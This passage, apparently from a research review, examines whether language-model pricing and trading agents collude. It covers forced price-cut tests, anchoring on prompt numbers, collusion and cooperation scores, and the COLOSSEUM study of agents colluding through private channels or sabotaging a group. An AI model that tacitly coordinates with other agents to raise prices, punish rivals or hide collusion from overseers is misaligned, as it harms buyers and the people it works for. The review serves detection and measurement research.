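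### High prices, disputed deterrence

None of these challenges overturns the finding that learners that train together charge supracompetitive prices, although the level of those prices depends on the set-up. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 100 without extending the training, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. A price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37 if both firms charge the average price. Calvano and colleagues, who let the learners play until their strategies were stable, found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices.

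Researchers still disagree about whether the threat of retaliation keeps these prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the agents simply stop trying alternatives once exploration ends. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy may differ. Software that calculates what other prices would have earned can find a profitable price cut that the agents overlooked, but it may still learn to collude if retaliation makes price cuts unprofitable. Separating trained pairs would lower prices at first under either explanation, but the 2020 rematching experiment suggests that algorithms that keep learning would raise them again.

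Researchers still use the forced-deviation test, and its result can depend on how they score it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) applies the test to learners that maximise average profit and therefore use no discount factor. Researchers have to choose a discount factor themselves to judge whether a price cut paid off, and if they choose zero, every cut counts as profitable.

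Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the high prices, the rival's price cut and the return to the old level, but explained them differently from Calvano and colleagues. A result can therefore be robust without confirming its explanation. Similarly, finding that language models set high prices under many different prompts would not establish that the threat of retaliation keeps those prices high. A forced-deviation test would be more informative if it also included price rises and longer deviations.

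## Is apparent collusion strategic, or does it come from anchors in the prompt?

Language-model agents have no strategy table to read, so researchers who want to know why they charge high prices can analyse what the agents write, look for patterns in their prices, or intervene in the market and see what happens. Fish and colleagues used all three methods with GPT-4 and concluded that its agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Tran and Yu forced price cuts on other models and found that few of them retaliated. Tran and Yu attribute most of the high prices to simple rules that ignore the market.

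### Five explanations

A high price has at least five possible explanations, which predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What the agent does when its rival cuts its price | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Cuts its own price enough to make the rival's cut unprofitable | Prices fall if agents care only about the present |
| Copying the rival | Charges what the rival last charged | The agent follows price rises too |
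| Fixed markup | Nothing | The agent charges the same price against any rival, or alone |
| Anchoring | Little or nothing | Prices move when an irrelevant number in the prompt changes |
| Misreading demand | Little, so the rival's cut pays | The agent also sets the wrong price when it is the only seller |

Copying is hard to separate from punishment because copying a rival's price cut can be enough to punish it. Suppose both firms in the standard duopoly charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63 for a single period, gaining 3.9 per 100 customers. If its rival then charges 1.63 just as the first firm returns to 1.81, the first firm loses 9.9. Tran and Yu therefore count copying as enforcement if it makes the original cut unprofitable, whatever rule produces it.

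Sellers also react to each other under ordinary competition. A best responder is a seller that always picks the most profitable price for the current period, given its rival's last price. When the rival makes a small price cut, a best responder cuts its own price by share₁ × share₂/(1 − share₁) times as much, where share₁ is its own share of potential customers and share₂ is its rival's. At the competitive price, where each firm serves 47 percent of potential customers, that fraction is 0.42, so only a clearly stronger response suggests punishment.

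The explanations can also be true together. A number in the prompt may determine where prices settle, while matching keeps them there.

### GPT-4's plans and prices

Fish and colleagues split the plans from their 42 main sessions into 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mention a price war. They used a language model's numerical representation of meaning to test whether each of the 239 was closer to "We should avoid a price war" or to "We should start a price war", and 221 were closer to the first. Sixty percent of those 221 came from agents with P1, the prompt that led to higher prices.

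To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset each session to an earlier period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its notes on past insights. They repeated this procedure, which they call implantation, with three sentences for both agents at every period from 2 to 13, producing 3,024 new prices. These were on average 0.039 higher than the originals, or 9 percent of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. The rise was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents, which may already have been avoiding price wars. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

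So the agents' notes influence their prices, but it is less clear that fear of retaliation is the reason, because the implanted sentences also contain instructions. One begins "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price", and another includes advice against constant undercutting. An agent could follow this advice without expecting its rival to react. Implanting the same advice without mentioning a price war would show how much the threat adds. The experiment also covers only the opening periods, when agents are still exploring, whereas the main results come from the end of each session.

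The third piece of evidence is a regression, which estimates how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the period before. For P1 agents after period 100, the result was

price = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price.

For P2 agents, the two coefficients were 0.280 and 0.022. Fish and colleagues interpret the positive coefficient on the rival's price as a sign of reward and punishment, and the coefficient on the agent's own price as a sign that the rewards and punishments persist.

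The estimated response is small, however, and would not deter a price cut. When a rival cuts its price by 10 cents, a P1 agent's next price is only about 1 cent lower, a quarter of the reduction a best responder would make. If a firm cut its price from 1.93 to 1.66 for one period, it would gain about 7 per 100 customers immediately and lose less than 3 afterwards. But the regression averages over the mostly small price changes of ordinary play, so it could miss a stronger response to a large cut.

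### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

A forced-deviation test is harder with language models than with trained Q-learning algorithms because a model's answers are partly random. A rival that lowers its price after a forced cut might have done so anyway. Tran and Yu address this by making two copies of the whole market mid-session, including each agent's history and notes. In only one copy, they replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period. Both copies use the same random seeds, which determine how a model picks among possible answers, so the agents should behave identically until the price cut appears in their records.

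The researchers checked the pairing by copying trading sessions without forcing any change. Qwen3-8B, running on their own server, gave the same answer in both copies 94 to 98 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did so 23 to 45 percent of the time because OpenAI's service follows seeds only approximately. This makes results for OpenAI's models noisier but doesn't bias them.

As a placebo, Tran and Yu run short-sighted agents, which are told to maximise profit in the current period only. These agents have no reason to punish anyone, so a result that also appears with them can't be evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu also multiply every monetary value in the market by ten. This doesn't change the index of any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, so a change in the index suggests that the agents are following a rule about numbers.

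As a last check that the test can detect punishment, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B agents to hold the monopoly price and to answer any clear price cut with a period at the competitive price. When one agent cut its price to the most profitable level, the other lowered its own by 1.72 times as much, and the cut cost the first agent more than two periods' worth of competitive profit.

### How untrained agents respond

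The table shows the results without such instructions. The gpt-oss models and GPT-5.2 used the P1 prompt and the notes designed by Fish and colleagues, and the other models used a simpler prompt. "Response" is the fall in the rival's price in the next period, as a fraction of a forced 10 percent cut. "Gain" is what the agent earned over several periods from cutting its price, in units of one period's competitive profit.

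| Model | Price index | Index with money × 10 | Response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.14 | +0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.09 (larger cut) | +3.83 (larger cut) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.06 | +0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | – | 0.42 | −0.28 |
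| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | – | 1.01 | −0.49 |

Qwen3-8B's high prices were a mistake rather than collusion. It charged about 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price, and the two firms made 11 percent less than they would have under competition. Either firm could have earned much more by lowering its price, because its rival hardly reacted to a cut.

Qwen3-32B looks more suspicious, but a placebo test with short-sighted agents gave similar results. In the original test, the average price was almost exactly the monopoly price, and profits were 39 percent above the competitive level. When one agent cut its price to the most profitable level, the other cut its own by 0.51 times as much, somewhat more than a best responder would. The short-sighted agents had nearly the same price index, 0.90, and a response of 0.48. Without the placebo, the high price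 and strong response could have been mistaken for mild punishment.

The gpt-oss agents priced close to the competitive level, where they had little to protect, so their weak responses don't show what they would do at higher prices. They do show that a positive regression coefficient on the rival's last price can't establish punishment. For short-sighted gpt-oss-20b agents, that coefficient was 0.21, twice the figure for GPT-4 with P1. Yet these agents had a price index of only 0.08 and followed a forced cut by 0.21, about half as much as a best responder would. This weakens the evidence that GPT-4 punished its rival but doesn't show that it failed to, since Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4.

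GPT-5.2 is the exception. When one agent's price was forced down by 10 percent, its rival lowered its own price by 1.01 times the cut and kept it lower for several periods. A best responder would have lowered it by 0.37 times the cut. Short-sighted GPT-5.2 agents lowered theirs by 0.45 times the cut for one period and then almost entirely stopped responding. The 1.01 estimate comes from 24 cuts in eight sessions, and its 95 percent confidence interval stays above 0.77 even if the cuts in each session count as a single observation.

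But GPT-5.2's readiness to retaliate rarely led to a successful cartel. Two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, and two settled at low prices. Another had unequal prices, and in the remaining two, prices were still falling when play ended. Average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, a difference that chance could explain.

Tran and Yu forced six more price cuts in each of the two cartel-like sessions. The rivals matched them almost exactly, and the cuts lost money. Cuts also lost money in a small placebo test at a similar price, partly because the agent that cut its price behaved differently afterwards. The loss alone is therefore weak evidence of enforcement, and the case for it depends on the size of the rivals' response.

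### A trader that misreads the market

A misread market can produce any level of apparent collusion. In the trading market that Tran and Yu use, two informed traders place orders alongside others who trade at random. Let s be the amount of random trading and b the size of an informed trader's order per unit of the asset's value. With two informed traders, the collusion index is

4 × (1 − 1.41 × b/s).

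Traders who understand this market double b when s doubles, which leaves the index unchanged. Qwen3-8B hardly adjusted b, which was 0.80 when s was 0.5 and 0.93 when s was 2. The index therefore rose from −5.1 (trading far more aggressive than competition) to 1.4 (trading more restrained than a perfect cartel).

GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning did adjust to s, and two such traders scored between 1.2 and 1.4 in both markets. Adding a third trader showed that these scores came from a rule of trading about half of what the model would trade alone, whether it had one rival or two. Each member of a cartel of three would trade less than that. GPT-5.5 scored almost exactly zero in both markets, the score expected of competitive traders.

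Traders without instructions to punish deviations did not appear to enforce collusion. Across 140 tests that forced a deviation, two found a significant response, compared with about three expected by chance.

### Equal profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu also trained agents that were indistinguishable on every outcome measure. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more.

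Some copies trained against a copycat that charged whatever the agent had charged in the previous period. Undercutting the copycat brought only a brief gain, so these agents learned to keep prices high. Other copies trained against a cheater that usually charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of periods. A costly price war would have stopped the cheating for ten periods, but the agents almost never tried one and instead learned to match each cut.

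The researchers then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. In the first training run of each kind, both pairs charged 2.00, twice their cost, in nearly every period and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. When one copycat-trained agent cut its price by 10 percent, the other did not respond, and the agent that cut gained 0.39 periods' worth of competitive profit. When a cheater-trained agent made the same cut, the other matched it in full, and the agent that cut lost 0.18 periods' worth. Cheater-trained agents also matched price rises, so their rule was to copy the other agent. With one agent of each kind in the same market, the test correctly identified the cheater-trained agent as the enforcer. A regression would have been useless for either pair because their prices hardly varied.

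The enforcement was fragile, appearing in four of nine training runs and narrowly in two of those four. In the first run, price cuts of up to 5 percent still raised a firm's profit even though its rival matched them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and a slightly lower price earns both firms more. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until they charged cost or less.

The price probably came from a preference for a round number or a simple multiple of cost, while price matching protected it from large cuts. Such a pair's price can therefore reflect both an anchor and strategy.

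### Currency units and other numbers

Multiplying all monetary values by ten shifted the index for six of the seven configurations that Tran and Yu ran with their simpler prompt. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98 because the agents raised their average markup over cost about sevenfold instead of tenfold. The index would have dropped to about −0.8 if they had added the same number of dollars to cost in both markets, and would not have changed if they had always charged the same multiple of cost. The result shows that the size of the numbers matters, but it doesn't show which number the agents were anchored to.

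The paper also classifies gpt-oss-20b as anchored because its index rose from 0.13 to 0.24. That is a price difference of only about 5 cents in the original currency, so the label covers models with very different degrees of sensitivity.

A fixed markup can also make agents look competitive. When Qwen3-0.6B trained only against itself, it learned to charge 50 cents above cost. At a cost of 1, this gave a price of 1.50, close to the competitive price of 1.47. At a cost of 10, the agents still charged only 10.50, although the competitive price was 14.73.

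A stable index also doesn't show that agents are strategic. One copycat-trained pair kept an index of 1.17 in both currencies but never responded to a price cut, because it always charged twice its cost. The index of one pair that did enforce its price fell from 1.17 to −1.03 when the currency changed. The currency test can reveal a rule about numbers, but testing whether agents enforce a price requires a forced price cut.

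The researchers tested anchoring more directly by adding the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt. Untrained Qwen3-0.6B then opened at exactly 1.34 in 51 percent of cases, and its median price fell from 8.60 to 1.55. Of 19 trained versions, 16 opened at 1.34 at least 97 percent of the time, and 12 then kept that price in at least 90 percent of all periods. Most of them had previously charged 2.00. When the researchers gave one of these agents a reference price of 1.70 instead, it charged about 1.70.

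This is strong evidence of anchoring in small models. However, the number was labeled a "reference price", so an agent might have thought it was relevant and taken it as advice. Giving the same number an unrelated label, such as "product code", would be a stricter test.

### The price ceiling

Fish and colleagues' prompts contain a more likely anchor, a statement that no customer would pay more than a certain amount. They set this ceiling at 2.34 times the monopoly price, or $4.51 when the cost is $1, to discourage absurdly high prices. They drew the multiplier at random from between 1.5 and 2.5 but used the same one throughout. They also divided the sessions equally among three currency units.

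These choices only partly answer the anchoring objection. Using three currencies makes it unlikely that a preference for one number, such as 2.00, explains high prices in all of them. But the cost and the ceiling scaled with the currency, so an agent that always charged twice its cost, or 40 percent of the ceiling, would give the same result in each.

Other evidence suggests that the ceiling was not decisive. P1 and P2 agents saw the same ceiling, so it can't explain why P1 led to higher prices. Final prices were far below it, and by period 12 one agent had noted that prices near $4.51 brought very low profits. When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the best price in all three currencies within 100 periods and then earned at least 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of the remaining periods. It could evidently learn from sales, at least when no rival kept changing prices.

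The ceiling might still matter by raising the first price, because agents like those in Lee's markets may stop adjusting before they fully correct it. In Cahyono's pricing trial, the agents without memory that opened above the monopoly price had the same prompts. The ceiling may have raised their opening prices, or they may have been exploring before they knew anything about demand.

When Tran and Yu reused these prompts, they drew a new ceiling for each session, between 1.5 and 2.5 times the monopoly price. Comparing those ceilings with opening and final prices would be a simple first test of anchoring, though eight GPT-5.2 sessions are too few to detect a moderate effect.

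### What the agents write

Written reasoning sometimes describes behaviour accurately. One GPT-5.2 agent planned to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and GPT-5.2 agents did match forced cuts. Such a rule appeared in 9 of their 16 final plans, compared with 3 of 12 for short-sighted GPT-5.2 agents and 6 of 40 for gpt-oss-20b.

In other models, mentions of retaliation did not lead to actual retaliation. Price wars or retaliation came up in 9 percent of Mistral-7B's responses and about 15 percent of those from Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but neither model responded to price cuts more strongly than a best responder would. Price wars or retaliation came up in 46 percent of GPT-5.2's responses.

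More talk of price wars doesn't necessarily mean higher prices. Fish and colleagues added a line to P2 telling agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. The line may have made agents write more about the future by drawing attention to it, even though it told them to value the future less.

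An agent's written plan may not reveal its reasons, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer, and a phrase like "avoid a price war" may simply be common in business writing. But notes that software feeds back into the next prompt can also shape later decisions, as implantation showed. A plan is therefore useful for deciding which behaviour to test. If an agent writes that it will match price cuts, a researcher can force a cut and check whether the agent matches it.

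### Different answers for different agents

For GPT-4 with the P1 prompt, a strategic explanation is plausible but unproven. The model could find a profitable price when alone, and implanted sentences about price wars raised its prices. But neither Fish and colleagues nor Tran and Yu forced a GPT-4 agent to cut its price to measure how its rival responded.

For GPT-5.2 with the same prompt and notes, there is good evidence that agents match price cuts because they give weight to future profit. Matching can sustain a high price once both firms have reached one, which they did in a minority of sessions. Matching doesn't explain why one pair settled above the monopoly price, where both firms would have gained from charging less.

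Most of the smaller untrained models that charged high prices did not defend them, and their prices usually moved with the currency. Anchoring and misreading demand fit this better than collusion does. Anchoring is hard to separate from misreading demand, because an agent that can't work out demand has little to go on except the numbers in its prompt. Qwen3-4B is a partial exception, since its prices were far too high in both currencies. The small DeepSeek model that charged too much even as the only seller also seems to have misread demand.

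The set-up matters as well as the model. Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2's pricing only with the notes from the earlier study, so they can't tell how much those notes contribute to its retaliation. Notes and long reasoning are not enough to produce retaliation, because gpt-oss-20b had both in one experiment and followed a 10 percent price cut by only 0.05. Running GPT-5.2 without the notes would show whether it needs them to retaliate.

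## What does a collusion or cooperation score measure?

In Tran and Yu's experiments, two pairs of trained agents charged the same price, earned the same profit and had the same collusion index, but only one pair responded to price cuts. Whether both pairs colluded depends on whether the definition of collusion requires that response.

Under an outcome definition, sellers collude if they charge prices above the competitive level, which harms buyers. A strategy definition also requires that the expectation of punishment keeps those prices high.

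### The case for judging by prices

Keppo and colleagues defend the outcome definition by arguing that consumers are harmed by "elevated prices, not the cognitive process producing them". They add that nobody can verify how a language model reaches a price. The same is true of executives, so authorities target what firms do rather than how they think.

The standard duopoly supports their point about harm. Its demand formula gives 100 potential customers a surplus of about 72 when both firms charge the competitive price and 33 when both charge the monopoly price. The surplus falls to 11 at 2.31, the average price charged by Keppo and colleagues' patient GPT-5-mini agents. Those agents had probably overshot the monopoly price by mistake, but their customers were worse off than under a perfect cartel. A definition of collusion that required punishment might exclude these agents.

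Keppo and colleagues look for prices that stay close together and above the competitive level. They say this separates genuine collusion from convergence on a competitive price. It does, but two sellers that ignored each other and always charged twice their cost would also meet both criteria.

Their other checks are more informative. As the only seller, their main model found the monopoly price to within 1 percent, so misreading demand is a less likely explanation for its high prices. Its prices also fell to the competitive level when both sellers valued only current profits. Researchers can therefore learn something about strategy from outcomes if they compare them across conditions that should affect the threat of punishment.

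### The case for judging by reactions

Tran and Yu argue that the remedy for high prices depends on their cause. If sellers overcharge because they misread the market, they are losing money, and better software or one competent new seller could bring prices down. But if sellers punish price cuts, a competent new seller may find that matching the high price is more profitable than undercutting it.

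Tran and Yu measure only how a rival responds to a price cut and whether the cut is profitable, so this definition is largely unaffected by the objection that nobody can verify intent. Their test requires a copy of the market and about as many model calls as the original experiment. A regulator usually can't copy a firm's live market. It would have to build a replica or compare similar markets, with less certain results, so prices may be the only practical evidence in live markets.

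The distinction is also less sharp for language models than for human cartels, as Tran and Yu acknowledge. A new prompt might remove punishment just as easily as it might remove a mistaken pricing rule. Tran and Yu rebuilt one high-priced GPT-5.2 session with the same history and written plan to match price cuts, but told the agents to maximise only current profit. The agents then followed cuts no further than a best responder would. A market without punishment isn't necessarily harmless either, because software that reacts to rivals' prices can raise prices even without collusion.

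The two definitions support different claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Buyers paid more than under competition | Prices, compared with the right competitive benchmark |
| The sellers gained | Profits |
| A seller that cuts its price will lose by it | The rival's response to a forced price cut |
| High prices would survive better software | Each seller's most profitable plan, given how its rival reacts |
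| The sellers broke competition law | Usually evidence of an agreement, which neither definition requires |

### The same orders, three different scores

A collusion index can change even when the agents behave in exactly the same way. Tran and Yu's trading market provides a clear example.

In this market, two informed traders each order b units per unit of an asset's value, while others order at random. A market maker moves the price in proportion to the total order.

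The market's depth, s, is the typical size of the random orders divided by the typical size of the asset's value. In a deeper market, the same informed order moves the price less. Two competing traders would each order 0.707s per unit of value, while members of a cartel would each order 0.530s. The collusion index places the actual order between these two:

index = (0.707s − b) / (0.707s − 0.530s) = 4 × (1 − 1.414 × b/s).

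The ratio b/s is the order size relative to market depth. The 1.414 is the square root of the number of traders, two, and it makes the index zero when both traders order the competitive amount. The 4 is the competitive order divided by the gap between the competitive and cartel orders, and it is also the score when neither trader ever trades.

Now suppose both traders always order 0.6 times the asset's value. The last column, like the formula, assumes that the market maker keeps the pricing rule suited to competitive traders.

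| Depth (s) | Competitive order | Cartel order | Actual order | Index | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.60 | −2.8 | A loss |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 11% above competitive |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 2.3 | 9% below competitive |

At a depth of 1, the traders' orders and profits both resemble those of a fairly successful cartel (a perfect cartel would earn 12.5 percent more than competing traders). The same rule loses money in the thin market, and in the deep one it earns the traders less than competition would. A researcher who tested only the market with a depth of 1 would have little reason to doubt that the traders were acting as a cartel.

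The index is calculated correctly in all three markets, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of how much the traders collude. A change of depth, like a change of currency, doesn't alter the index of any equilibrium. If the index moves, that suggests the traders are following a rule that ignores the market, unless they have switched equilibria. A constant index proves much less, because traders who always ordered 0.6 times s would score 0.6 everywhere without punishing anyone.

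### When messages and actions disagree

Other studies look for collusion in what agents write. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares a score based on messages with one based on actions. Its agents share a task, such as dividing up software jobs, and are supposed to maximise the group's total reward. Collusion here means that some agents pursue their own aim at the group's expense.

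For the first score, GPT-5.4 rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The second score, the coalition advantage, uses regret, which is the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. It is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the suspected colluders, so it is positive when the suspects came closer, on average, to the best reward they could have earned.

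The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. Across 19 models, the message score rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval (−0.52 to 1.19) includes zero, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

The paper's main text gives more weight to the actions, reporting that the advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect, 11 or more models would still show a rise about a third of the time. A follow-up with more runs did find a significant gain for GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers had picked because its first result was high.

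Models with larger increases in the message score also did not tend to have larger increases in advantage, even when the prompt told the pair to maximise its joint reward. Kimi-K2-Instruct agents given such instructions planned to collude but gained little, although better choices were available. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". They use "hidden collusion" for the opposite case, where agents gain an advantage without sending suspicious messages.

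Neither score measures collusion alone. In one private message from an unprompted run, an agent claims a job that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. Two agents with an extra channel may also choose better jobs just because they can plan more. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication.

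The damage colluders do also depends on their power. In a simulated hospital, agents instructed to sabotage the group caused a loss of 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 when one of them controlled the supplies, and 0.07 to 0.20 when none did.

Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the model judge's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as their ratings agreed with one another. This supports using the judge to rate messages, but it can't show that the messages led to harmful actions.

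### Disposition, obedience or a familiar game?

A high cooperation rate could mean that a model generally tends to cooperate, that it is following its instructions, or that it has recognised a famous game. Ye and colleagues use the payoffs from Robert Axelrod's well-known computer tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0), and a model's training data probably included the fact that Tit-for-Tat won them.

A single rate from one version of the game can't distinguish between these explanations. A general inclination should persist when the story and payoffs change, but a remembered answer may not. If the model is obeying its persona, its behavior should vary with the persona, as GPT-5.2's cooperation did when the instruction to be competitive became more prominent.

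Changing the incentives is more informative. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares repeated games with a fixed partner to repeated games with changing partners. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, who could reciprocate. Most of the open models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. Their cooperation doesn't seem to depend on the prospect of reciprocity, so calling it strategic would be a mistake.

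Even a close match with human results can be misleading about how individual agents behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of agents in a networked Prisoner's Dilemma reproduced the early decline and later levelling off of human cooperation, but individual agents did not behave like individual people.

*CoopEval* (2026) starts with games played only once, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2, and then changes the incentives by adding mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. An agent that always cooperates would score well with any mechanism, but adding one would not raise its cooperation rate. The increase is therefore a better measure of whether an agent responds to incentives than the rate itself.

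### Validity belongs to the claim

Psychologists have long faced similar problems with intelligence tests, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five forms of validity. The last column applies them to the collusion index.

| Form | Question | For a collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | A price index can miss sellers who divide the market |
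| Criterion | Does the score agree with an accepted standard or predict a later outcome? | There is no agreed set of confirmed language-model cartels to check it against |
| Construct | Does the score capture the concept and nothing else? | Sellers who overcharge by mistake also score highly |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Real sellers have changing customers and limited stock |
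| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A regulator may choose the wrong remedy |

Construct validity requires, among other things, that different measures of the same concept agree (convergent validity). The two scores in *COLOSSEUM* disagreed. Construct validity also requires a score to distinguish the concept from similar ones (discriminant validity). Tran and Yu's short-sighted placebo agents test this, because they should score low.

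Salaudeen and colleagues say that validity is not a fixed property of a test, and quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An average price of 1.80 is good evidence that two particular agents charged more than competitors would in one simulated market. It is weaker evidence that they colluded, and weaker still that the model they run on tends to collude.

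*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same five forms to groups of agents. One example is a coordination benchmark that counts messages expressing agreement. The Qwen3-8B traders that kept proposing to act together but lowered their joint profit would have scored well on it.

Judgements of validity also depend on how strictly the evidence is scored. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour for content, construct and external validity. They left out criterion validity because no gold standard exists. The evidence on whether models understand their own situation was firmly negative under strict scoring but could become weakly positive under generous scoring. Part of the difficulty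 was that the tests could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. Similarly, a cooperation rate can't distinguish a disposition to cooperate from familiarity with the game.

Collusion research has a clearer basis for measurement than many other areas of AI evaluation. Pricing studies at least have exact benchmarks and two clear definitions to choose between. By contrast, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks either used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or didn't define it at all.

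### When sensitivity is a defect

Changing GPT-5.2's persona from prose to a list lowered its cooperation rate from 98 to 23 percent. The score was accurate, since the agents did defect more. The drop undermines the claim that GPT-5.2 is a cooperative model, though the model did cooperate when its persona was written in prose.

Reid and colleagues take a similar view, writing that anyone who changes the prompt is "effectively testing a different agent". They still recommend rewording prompts without changing their intent, to see whether the group behaves differently. A result for one prompt is a better guide for a firm that will deploy that exact prompt than for a researcher who wants to describe the model in general.

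If a score changes when nothing relevant to the concept has changed, as with the traders who always order 0.6 times the value, the problem is in the score itself. Using the same formula everywhere doesn't prevent this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

Some changes to the setup should change the score. If the threat of future punishment keeps prices high, the index should drop to zero when sellers stop caring about the future. It did for Keppo and colleagues' main model, which supports their interpretation. The index barely moved for Tran and Yu's Qwen3-32B agents, which is evidence against collusion, even though a stable score might seem more reliable. The size of the change also matters. GPT-5-mini's price fell well below the competitive level in the same test,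 so the theory explains only part of the drop.

When two prompts differ in both wording and advice, as Fish and colleagues' P1 and P2 do, it is harder to say whether the score should change. The price gap between P1 and P2 weakens a claim about GPT-4's general tendency to collude, but it is the relevant finding if the claim is about how advice affects pricing.

A conclusion can hold even when the score behind it depends on the prompt's wording. Tran and Yu gave a single Qwen3-8B trader several descriptions of the same market. With the original description, it ordered 0.66 per unit of value at a depth of 0.5 and 0.82 at a depth of 2. With a terse description, it ordered 1.32 and 1.60. The best orders are 0.50 and 2.00. The terse wording roughly doubled the orders, so neither set of numbers describes the model in general. But with both descriptions, the order grew by less than a quarter between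 the two depths, when it should have quadrupled. A description in the standard terms of financial theory produced an increase of only 40 percent. The finding that this model responds little to market depth therefore holds under each of these wordings.

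## Do the findings carry over to other models and to deployed agents?

Before running their pricing experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models as the only seller in the market. Only GPT-4 settled on the best price. Llama 2 gave garbled answers, and Claude 2.1 twice declined to set a price. The main results therefore describe GPT-4, the one model that could do the task, under two prompts around the start of 2024. Researchers have since tested newer models in the same simulated market, and a few studies have examined pricing software in real markets.

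### New conditions for GPT-4

Fish and colleagues first varied the market while keeping the same model. In one test, the appeal of buying nothing varied randomly from period to period, and an extra sentence warned the agents that the same price might earn different profits on different days. GPT-4 still priced above the competitive level under both P1 and P2, and prices were still higher under P1. This was a mild test, because the noise changed sales by only about 1 percent at the competitive price and 5 percent at the monopoly price.

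In another test, one firm had a better product (a quality of 2.75 instead of 2). Both firms again charged more than they would under competition. Prices for each product were higher with prompt P1 than with P2, but with 12 runs per prompt, the difference could be due to chance.

The test with "heterogeneous" pricing agents paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, so the two firms used different prompts but the same model. Both charged supracompetitive prices, but the P1 agent charged more and the P2 agent made more profit. P1 agents also charged less against a P2 agent than against another P1 agent, so the effect of a firm's prompt depends partly on its rival's prompt.

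The finding carried over less well to auctions. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other a reminder that higher bids win more often. With the reminder about lower payments, each agent earned 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, about a quarter of what two perfectly colluding bidders could earn. With the reminder about winning more often, each earned 0.6 percent. The abstract says the results extend to auctions, but they did so under only one of the two prompts.

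### GPT-5.2 in two laboratories

Two teams have tested GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with the P1 instructions, the same kind of notes and high reasoning effort. Fish and colleagues conclude that it still sets prices above the competitive level. Tran and Yu stress that it rarely reaches a cartel and that its average profit is not significantly above the competitive level. The table shows both teams' results on the same scales.

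| | Fish and colleagues | Tran and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 21, in three currency units | 8, in one currency unit |
| Periods per session | 300 | 100 |
| Periods scored | 251–300 | 51–100 |
| Average price | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| Average price index | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Average profit, competitive = 1 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Median profit, competitive = 1 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

The team more sceptical about collusion found higher prices. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the price index runs from 0.51 to 1.95, so the average price was clearly above the competitive level. The interval for profit runs from 0.87 to 1.41, which includes both no gain and the 1.22 that the other team measured, so the two sets of results are compatible.

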